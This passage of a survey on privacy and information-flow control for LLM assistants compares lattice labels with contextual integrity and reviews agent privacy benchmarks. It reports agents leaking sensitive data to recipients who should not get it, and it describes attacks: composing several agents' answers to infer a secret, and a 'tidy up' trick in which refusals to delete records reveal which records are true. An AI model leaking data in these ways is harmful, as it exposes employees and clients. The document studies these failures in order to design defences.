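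Ashby and colleagues deny that the Chinese Wall is an aggregation problem. In their view, two banks' files are no more secret together than apart, and the policy bases access on what someone has already read. Foley's *Lattices for Security Policies* (1990), by contrast, describes multilevel, aggregation and Chinese Wall policies in one framework. The dispute matters little for enforcement, because protecting a directory also requires a record of what each person has read. Without one, a user could collect the directory one entry at a time.

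### Agents that give away a secret in pieces

Language models make inference and aggregation more pressing problems because they are good at combining facts. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agent systems, distinguishes between secrets that someone can deduce from one response and secrets that emerge only from several. It calls the second kind *composition* and finds that controls checking one step at a time address it least.

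In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested composition by giving each of several agents one table that was harmless by itself. In one example, the first table matched customer numbers to names, the second matched them to purchases, and the third came from insurance claims. John had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but had no diagnosed heart condition. An attacking agent that questioned all three agents could conclude that he was monitoring himself for one.

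The researchers used 119 scenarios that included both sensitive and harmless conclusions, all of which required combining several agents' answers, so an agent that refused everything would score badly. The attacker was always Qwen3-32B, an open model, and the researchers gave it a correct plan for its questions so that poor planning would not hide a leak. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of sensitive cases in which the attacker learned nothing about the secret, and the second is the percentage of harmless cases that succeeded.

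| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step before answering | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also receive a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also receive the agent's own query history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimate what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
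| One agent votes several times, any vote can block | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Agents share their histories, any agent can block | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

The first row is worse than it looks, because these agents apparently did not distinguish sensitive questions from harmless ones. With Qwen3-32B as the defender, the attacker learned nothing in 31.1% of the sensitive cases, but the same share of harmless cases also failed. For Gemini, both figures were 34.1%. The attacker may simply have made mistakes at about that rate.

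Giving each agent a history of the questions put to it helped GPT-5 a great deal, Gemini slightly and Qwen3-32B not at all. The attack was spread across several agents, so each saw only part of it. Sharing the histories should solve that, and with Qwen3-32B and Gemini it preserved more harmless cases than the other strong defences. But that defence also let any agent block an answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. A single Qwen3-32B agent with repeated votes withheld more secrets without seeing any other agent's history.

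Gemini agents with shared histories did best, both protecting the secret and answering the harmless question in 61.8% of scenario pairs. The scenarios used small, invented tables, and all but the first defence included a list of the combinations to protect. A real organisation would seldom have such a list, and its documents would offer many more ways to infer the same secret. A stronger attacker than Qwen3-32B might also need fewer questions.

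*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies a different leak, in which agents that each hold private information work in sequence. It measures how much their outputs reveal about that information, even if no agent states it openly. Labels can handle this case because an agent that reads a secret passes the secret's label to the next agent. The same method doesn't work for John's purchases, because none of the three tables had a secret label to pass on.

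A model can also supply some of the pieces itself, as Tianshi Li's search agents did when they matched anonymous interviews to published papers. Like the fact that all warships carry the same weapons, the papers were the extra information that made the inference possible.

### Which old remedies suit an assistant

Of these remedies, tracking past access carries over best to language-model systems. The assistant's software can record which documents entered the context, for whom and when, without relying on the model to report what it used. It can then label the context by applying ℓ to the whole set of documents, instead of joining their separate labels. If the firm decides that more than 50 of Bank A's loan records are Confidential together, the fifty-first record raises the context's label, whatever the model writes. The software has to keep this count for each employee across sessions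 and agents, like the read history in Brewer–Nash.

Like the join of every input, this method will often overcount. Auditing the answers would be more precise, but it is much harder with prose than with salary totals. A total can be written as one row of ones and zeros, but a sentence such as "the northern lenders are under more strain than they admit" cannot, so a model would have to judge what it reveals when combined with everything the reader has seen. The experiment with the shared histories shows that such judgements can help but are sometimes wrong, in both directions.

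Moving a sensitive link into its own table remains useful for structured data, but it fails when ordinary documents contain the same link. A model with access to a firm's emails is likely to find it. If people mention the bank's head office whenever they discuss "Project Heron", hiding the table of code names protects very little.

Listing the channels in advance is the least promising approach. DISSECT searched for links that the designers had declared, but a language model can also make links using its own knowledge of companies, people and places. If the firm installs a better model, it may open new channels without changing any document or label. To look for them, the firm can give the new model everything an analyst may read and test whether it can deduce the secrets on a known list. A success would identify a document to restrict, but a failure would show only that this model did not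 find a route in that test.

### What the user could have worked out alone

One could reply that the assistant has disclosed nothing, because Carla could have drawn the conclusion herself from documents she is allowed to read. The same argument justifies the join rule.

In terms of information, the reply is correct. Denning and Morgenstern measured how far a permitted fact x reveals a secret y by the share of uncertainty it removes:

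INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hₓ(y)) / H(y)

Here H(y) is the user's uncertainty about y, and Hₓ(y) is the uncertainty that remains once the user knows x. The value is 0 if x reveals nothing about y and 1 if x determines y completely. Denning and Morgenstern noted that this measure does not account for the computation needed to infer y from x. For example, an encrypted message usually determines the original text, because someone could try every key, but in practice nobody could finish the search.

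Many permitted collections have a weaker version of the same protection, because searching them by hand takes so long. Suppose the firm has 5,000 Internal documents that an analyst could read in ten minutes each. Reading them all would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, and comparing every pair would mean nearly 12.5 million comparisons. No analyst would do this out of curiosity. With an assistant, anyone in the firm can run the same search by asking one question.

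The reply is therefore persuasive when the conclusion is easy to draw. Carla can do the subtraction herself, so restricting the assistant would achieve little, and the firm should not have published the average loan rate. The reply is much less persuasive when the effort required was the only protection. The agency with the secret directory let an operator give out one number at a time because a caller who wanted them all would have needed thousands of calls, and somebody would have noticed.

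An assistant can preserve that difference if the firm limits how many distinct records it may combine for one person and logs its searches under that person's name. The limit would also stop some legitimate work. A market survey and an attempt to reconstruct a client's position may both need 300 loan records, and a count cannot distinguish them, so someone with authority over the data would have to approve the larger requests.

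## Contextual integrity compared with lattice labels

Two requests for the same loan records may differ only in purpose, which lattice labels do not record. *Contextual integrity*, an account of privacy from philosophy and law, includes purpose and role in judging whether a disclosure is proper. Under this account, a disclosure is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone gave the information.

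### A flow and the norms of its setting

Nissenbaum (2004) proposed contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with public surveillance. Cameras and shopper cards record what people do in front of others, so a theory that protects only secrets has trouble objecting to them. Nissenbaum argues that every setting, including public places, has norms about information. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medical care, where patients may properly discuss their physical condition but not their salary.

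In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum lists five things that a norm refers to: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information passes. When Ben tells the firm's human resources (HR) department that he is ill, he is both sender and subject, HR is the recipient, the type is health information, and the principle is confidentiality. If HR then tells Ben's manager, the subject and type stay the same, but the new flow breaks the principle.

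*Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2007) gives several other principles. Friends confide in each other, while patients do not expect their doctors to confide in them. A witness under oath has to answer. Consent is one principle among many, so contextual integrity does not reduce privacy to control over one's own data.

Under contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends partly on the roles in which people act. Voters cast secret ballots so that nobody can put pressure on them, but members of a parliament vote openly so that the public can hold them to account. Appropriateness also depends on the type of information, but the theory does not simply divide facts into public and private. In Nissenbaum's example, an employer should not ask a candidate for bank manager about marital status, but the same question is fine on a date.

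Critics have called contextual integrity conservative because it measures new practices against existing norms, and Nissenbaum partly agrees. A breach of those norms is a reason to examine the new practice, which may still serve the purposes of the setting better than the old one.

### One norm in temporal logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) expresses parts of this account in temporal logic, which can describe what has happened before an event and what must happen after it. As Radics (2009) summarises the model in *Privacy in Context*, each step in a system's history records who knows which facts about whom, who holds which role, and what action takes place. When one person sends another a message, the recipient then knows its contents.

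The model has two kinds of norm. A positive norm permits a flow if some condition holds, and a negative norm permits it *only* if some condition holds. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, combine them as follows:

maysend(p₁, p₂, m) = (φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φₙ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₖ⁻)

Person p₁ may send message m to p₂ if the flow satisfies at least one positive norm φ⁺ and every negative norm φ⁻. Every message in the history must pass this test.

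HIPAA, the US health privacy law, contains a negative norm about psychotherapy notes. In the same style, and without its exceptions, it reads

inrole(p₁, provider) ∧ inrole(q, patient) ∧ t ∈ psychotherapy-notes → ◇⁻ authorises(q, p₁, p₂, t)

Here q is the subject, t is the type of information, and ◇⁻ means "at some earlier time". If a provider sends a patient's psychotherapy notes to anyone, the patient must already have authorised it. Another clause lets providers share health information for treatment. Sending the notes to a second hospital that asks for them to treat the patient satisfies that positive norm, but is still unlawful without the authorisation. DeYoung and colleagues found that giving negative norms this priority matched the intent of the laws they studied.

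Norms of this kind can express conditions that labels cannot, but they also lack some useful properties of labels. In a lattice, two permitted steps never add up to a forbidden flow, but under contextual integrity this holds only where a norm requires it. For example, the US financial privacy law lets an outside company that receives customer data from a bank pass it on only where the bank could lawfully have disclosed it directly. Norms from different settings can also clash. *Formal Methods for Privacy* (Tschantz and Wing, 2009) gives the example of two US research funders, one of which keeps its reviewers anonymous to applicants while the other tells applicants who is on the review group. Any two labels have a join, but these funders would have to negotiate a compromise to run a joint programme.

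A temporal-logic formula also applies to one history at a time, whereas noninterference compares two. Tschantz and Wing cite a proof by McLean that no property of a single history can express noninterference. A calendar booking that depends on Bank A's loan file but quotes nothing from it does not violate any norm about message contents.

Applying the norms also requires knowing what a message contains. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, presents a later version of the logic in which the sender is assumed to tag each message with the types of information in it. A hospital's records system can do that, but a language model's own tags are not reliable, so the tags have to come from another source.

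### Three requests at the advisory firm

In the first case, Dev, who has no clients yet, is covering for Ana while she is on sick leave. He needs Bank A's loan file, which only Ana may read. In the second, a partner with clearance for every file asks the assistant about Bank A's loans out of curiosity. In the third, Ben's manager asks the assistant why Ben's report is late. The assistant can search HR's records, which mention an illness that would explain the delay.

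| Request | Labels as they stand | Contextual integrity | What labels would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev asks for Bank A's file | blocked | permitted while he covers for Ana | his role, with a start and end date |
| The partner asks out of curiosity | permitted | forbidden | the purpose of the request |
| Ben's manager asks about the delay | blocked, unless the manager may read HR records | forbidden, unless Ben agrees | the type of information, Ben's consent, and the purpose for which HR holds it |

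Nissenbaum's account concerns personal information, so it directly covers only the third case. The first two involve a company's secrets, and the account applies to them by analogy.

An administrator could give Dev access by adding him to the file's reader list, but he still could not read summaries Ana had made from the file, and somebody would have to remember to remove him later. A label that names the role "Bank A analyst" works better because it also covers the summaries, and Dev's access ends when he leaves the role. Brewer–Nash would still prevent Carla from covering for Ana.

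The partner's request is harder because need-to-know categories do not restrict someone who holds all of them. The assistant could ask for a reason and compare it with the list of engagements, but the partner can type a false one. In the logic of Datta and colleagues, only a human expert can confirm that a message serves a certain purpose. Requiring a reason would still discourage idle searches, since a false reason on record is more embarrassing than a search with no stated reason.

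Labels give the right result in Ben's case as long as the manager has no access to HR records. If the manager has access for another reason, such as approving leave, the label check passes and the assistant may mention Ben's illness when explaining the delay. Contextual integrity also explains why this disclosure matters beyond Ben's embarrassment. Nissenbaum observes that medical confidentiality encourages people to seek treatment, and employees who learn that HR passes on their illnesses will likewise stop telling HR about them.

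Labels can also be too strict. The manager needs to know that Ben is away until Thursday so that someone else can finish the report. HR may properly pass on the date, and may even have a duty to. But if the assistant reads the date in Ben's HR record, its answer carries the record's label and cannot reach the manager. Storing the dates of absence in a separate field with their own label solves this. If Ben wants the assistant to tell his manager about the illness, the system must also let him release his own information.

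### Adding role, purpose and time to a label

A label can include some of these conditions and still belong to a lattice. Instead of a set of readers, let it be a set of permitted combinations of reader, role and purpose. The join is again the intersection. Suppose Bank A's file allows (Ana, analyst, client work) and (Dev, cover, client work), while a pricing guide allows (Dev, cover, client work) and (Dev, cover, training). An answer based on both may go only to

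(Dev, cover, client work)

The argument for the conservative join still holds, because anyone who may receive the answer may receive every source under the same conditions. However, software outside the model has to supply the role and purpose, and a false purpose defeats the check just as a false label does.

An entry for Dev can expire when Ana returns, which stops him from reading more but does not remove what he has already read or saved. Tschantz and Wing note that when trust between people ends, the person who shared the information wants the other to forget it, which revoking access rights does not achieve.

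Other conditions do not fit a label at all. HIPAA lets a hospital list a comatose patient in its directory, provided it offers the patient a chance to object once practicable. Nobody can check at the moment of disclosure whether the hospital will make that offer. Datta and colleagues therefore let each condition be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a policy as the available records allow and returns the rest as a shorter policy, to check later or give to a human auditor.

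They also suggest running the algorithm before an action, when it would return one of three results: the action complies, the action breaks the policy, or the action complies if certain listed conditions hold. For the partner's request, the only condition listed would be that the request serves client work.

### How well models apply norms

The firm could ask a language model to judge each disclosure instead of writing these conditions into software. Researchers have tested models on such judgments since 2023, when Mireshghallah and colleagues released ConfAIde. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes ConfAIde's four levels as ranging from judging how sensitive information is in a given context to telling private information from public. A model could do well on such a test and still write an email that breaks the norm.

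PrivacyLens (2024) tests for that gap by examining both an agent's answers to questions about a privacy norm and what it finally does when using its tools. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, models that could state a privacy norm often failed to act on it, and instructions to protect privacy reduced improper disclosures without eliminating them. One likely reason is that a question about the norm draws the model's attention to it, whereas during a task the model has to recognize without prompting that an action would disclose information.

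Two benchmarks from 2025 extended the tests to other situations. AgentDAM has agents carry out tasks on websites and measures whether they use only the private data the task requires. CIMemories gives an assistant a store of facts about its user and measures how violations accumulate over many tasks. A fact that is appropriate in a message to a doctor may be inappropriate in one to a landlord, so the memory cannot have one privacy setting for all tasks.

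*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work like the advisory firm's. In each of its 125 scenarios, an employee asks an agent to gather material and send something to a particular recipient. The material contains four *essential* entries, which the recipient needs, and four *sensitive* ones, which the recipient should not get. The table gives results for six of the nine models, in per cent.

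| Model | Sensitive entries leaked | Scenarios with any leak | Essential entries conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 21.3 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 21.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.2 | 27.8 | 93.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6 | 31.1 | 96.2 |
| Grok-3 | 26.7 | 50.9 | 95.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least but left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Agents that conveyed more essential information tended to leak more, with a correlation of about 0.4. Larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem.

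Models also leaked significantly more when writing to a superior than to a subordinate. GPT-5 leaked something in 36% of messages to superiors, 24% of those to subordinates and 17% of those to outsiders. Grok-3 was prone to disclosing personal data to colleagues and superiors. A model is likely to make the same mistake when Ben's manager asks about the late report, because the illness is relevant, true and helpful, and nothing in the request suggests that it is confidential.

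Ten such tasks, each with an independent 27.8% chance of a leak, would have a 96% chance of at least one leak. The firm's actual rate would probably be lower, since few tasks involve four secrets at once. The measurements are also rough. GPT-5.2 wrote the entries, simulated the tools and graded the results, and human annotators agreed with its grades 83–91% of the time. None of the models tested is newer than GPT-5, so current models may do better.

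All of these leaks happened without an attacker. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, one of the older instruction-based defences leaked 1.9–3.0% of the protected items under earlier attacks and 44–76% under the three new ones. In one of the new attacks, the attacker gives the assistant a shared page that mixes true and invented records and asks it to tidy up. The assistant reveals which records are true by refusing to delete them. None of its messages contains a secret, so checking messages against a norm would not detect the disclosure.

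### Whether the benchmarks test contextual integrity

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that most research applying contextual integrity to language models uses its vocabulary but not its basic tenets, which can lead to wrong conclusions and flawed designs. They also criticise the experiments for overlooking how much a model's answer can depend on the wording of the question and the order of the options.

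A test of whether a model can identify sensitive facts is particularly far from contextual integrity, because Nissenbaum rejects the division into sensitive and ordinary facts. A model could pass by learning that health, pay and religion are sensitive topics. It would then refuse to tell Ben's doctor about his illness, but would have no reason to withhold Bank A's office move from Carla.

CI-Work avoids the simplest form of this mistake, because its entries are sensitive only in relation to a particular recipient and task. For example, a colleague needs to know a negotiator's lowest acceptable price, but revealing it to the other side would be damaging. But no scenario includes the norms of a real organisation. A language model decided what counted as a violation, and people agreed with 82.5–95% of its labels. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a general sense of what is proper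 at work, although two real firms may have opposite rules about who learns of an employee's illness.

A better test would hold the information fixed and change one parameter at a time. For example, the same sentence about Ben's illness could go to HR, to his manager or to the company doctor, with and without his consent. A model that applies norms should change its answer when a different norm applies, whereas one that only recognises sensitive topics would not.

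Any test or policy also needs a source of norms. For *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues collected the privacy expectations of more than 450 people and turned them into rules that a computer can check. Laws are another source. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) observes that the formal models assume explicit norms, well-defined contexts and known roles, none of which social networks have. A bank's client files nearly meet these assumptions, but an office chat channel that mixes project news with birthday plans does not.

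### Training models on norms

*GoldCoin* (2024) trains models to apply the norms of a written law, HIPAA's Privacy Rule. GPT-4 classified 309 of 691 clauses as permitting or forbidding a transmission and wrote a short story illustrating each one, specifying the sender, recipient, subject, information type and purpose. *GoldCoin* then trained four small open models on these stories and tested them on real court cases. This method gives models norms to learn rather than a list of sensitive topics, but only for settings whose rules are already written down.

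*Context Reasoner* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning about privacy and safety rules by rewarding good answers. It defines a set of flows as compliant if each flow satisfies at least one transmission principle. Read literally, this definition covers only positive norms. The second hospital's request for psychotherapy notes would pass because treatment is a permitted purpose, even though the law also requires the patient's authorisation. Training will reproduce such gaps in the definition.

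Even with a correct definition, training gives no bound on errors for a request that someone has worded to exploit them.

### Filters between agents

Other designs prevent the person requesting information from influencing the decision about what to share. AirGapAgent (Bagdasarian et al., 2024) gives an assistant only the data relevant to its task when it deals with an outside party, so an outsider who manipulates the assistant can extract only that data. This resembles a Bell–LaPadula session with a fixed level, except that access depends on a model's judgement of relevance rather than a comparison of labels.

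The difficulty is that an assistant may not know in advance what it will need. Abdelnabi and colleagues study an assistant that plans a trip by negotiating with a travel agency's agent. The user wants certain bookings only if earlier ones work out, so releasing all the relevant data at the start would reveal too much. They place three filters, which they call firewalls, around the assistant:

- The *input firewall* converts the agency's free text into a fixed format for the task.
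- The *data firewall* reduces the user's data to what the task needs. For example, it might pass on that the user prefers mid-range hotels but not the dates and amounts of past bookings.
- The *trajectory firewall* corrects actions that depart from the user's goals, such as accepting a more expensive room after repeated sales pitches.

GPT-4 wrote the rules for the last two filters after comparing simulated conversations with honest and malicious agencies. With the firewalls in place, leaks of private data fell from 70% to less than 2%, and attacks that deleted calendar entries fell from 45% to 0%.

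These results support keeping the filter separate, because the agency never communicates with the data firewall and so cannot try to persuade it. They are weaker evidence that models can apply norms in general, because the rules came from simulations of the same travel task. A language model also still applies those rules, as in the OpenClaw monitor that checks answers between agents. The advisory firm would need separate rules for each kind of exchange and would have to simulate its opponents well enough to find the leaks before they did.

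### Norms for the policy, labels for enforcement

The main advantage of labels is that the decision to block an email does not depend on how the sender worded the request, whether the model noticed a conflict or how many times someone tries. If the rule is wrong, an auditor can find the mistake by reading it. The disadvantage is that a crude rule makes the same mistakes every time, and people work around it. A firm whose labels keep blocking staff like Dev will eventually give everyone clearance for everything, and the labels will no longer keep anything from the curious partner.

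Norms describe all three cases correctly because they use the same facts that people use. But a model that applies them makes mistakes, and someone who wants Bank A's loan file can search for those mistakes. The error rates in CI-Work might be acceptable for an assistant that drafts emails for its user to check, but they are far too high for one that sends emails without review.

The two approaches can be combined, with people using norms to write the policy and software using labels to enforce it. This idea predates language-model agents. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017) discusses software that stops data leaving an organisation, and describes translating norms into precise rules and passing them to a separate engine. A correct system would allow exactly the flows that fit the norms.

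DeYoung and colleagues estimated that software could enforce 47 of 84 clauses in HIPAA and 12 of 15 in the financial privacy law with little or no human checking of each transmission. The remaining clauses often concern purpose, belief or future duties, which are the reasons for using norms. The translation was also laborious, and the formal version of the two laws, with the legal text and explanations, took about 120 pages.

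Labels also provide a reliable record of what a message may contain, which the logic lacks. Once the assistant has read Ben's HR record, the label on its context marks everything it writes as possibly containing health information.

A model can still contribute at run time if the firm allows it only to add refusals to those of the label check. Its mistakes then cannot release a message that the labels would have stopped, although its refusals may still reveal a little. This suits the partner's request and the manager with access to HR records, because the labels permit too much in both cases. FlowSeal's judge can remove refusals instead, so its mistakes can release secrets.

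Dev needs the opposite change, because the labels permit too little. No model has to make that decision either. Whoever arranged for Dev to cover for Ana already knows the dates, and can enter them with his role before he asks for the file.
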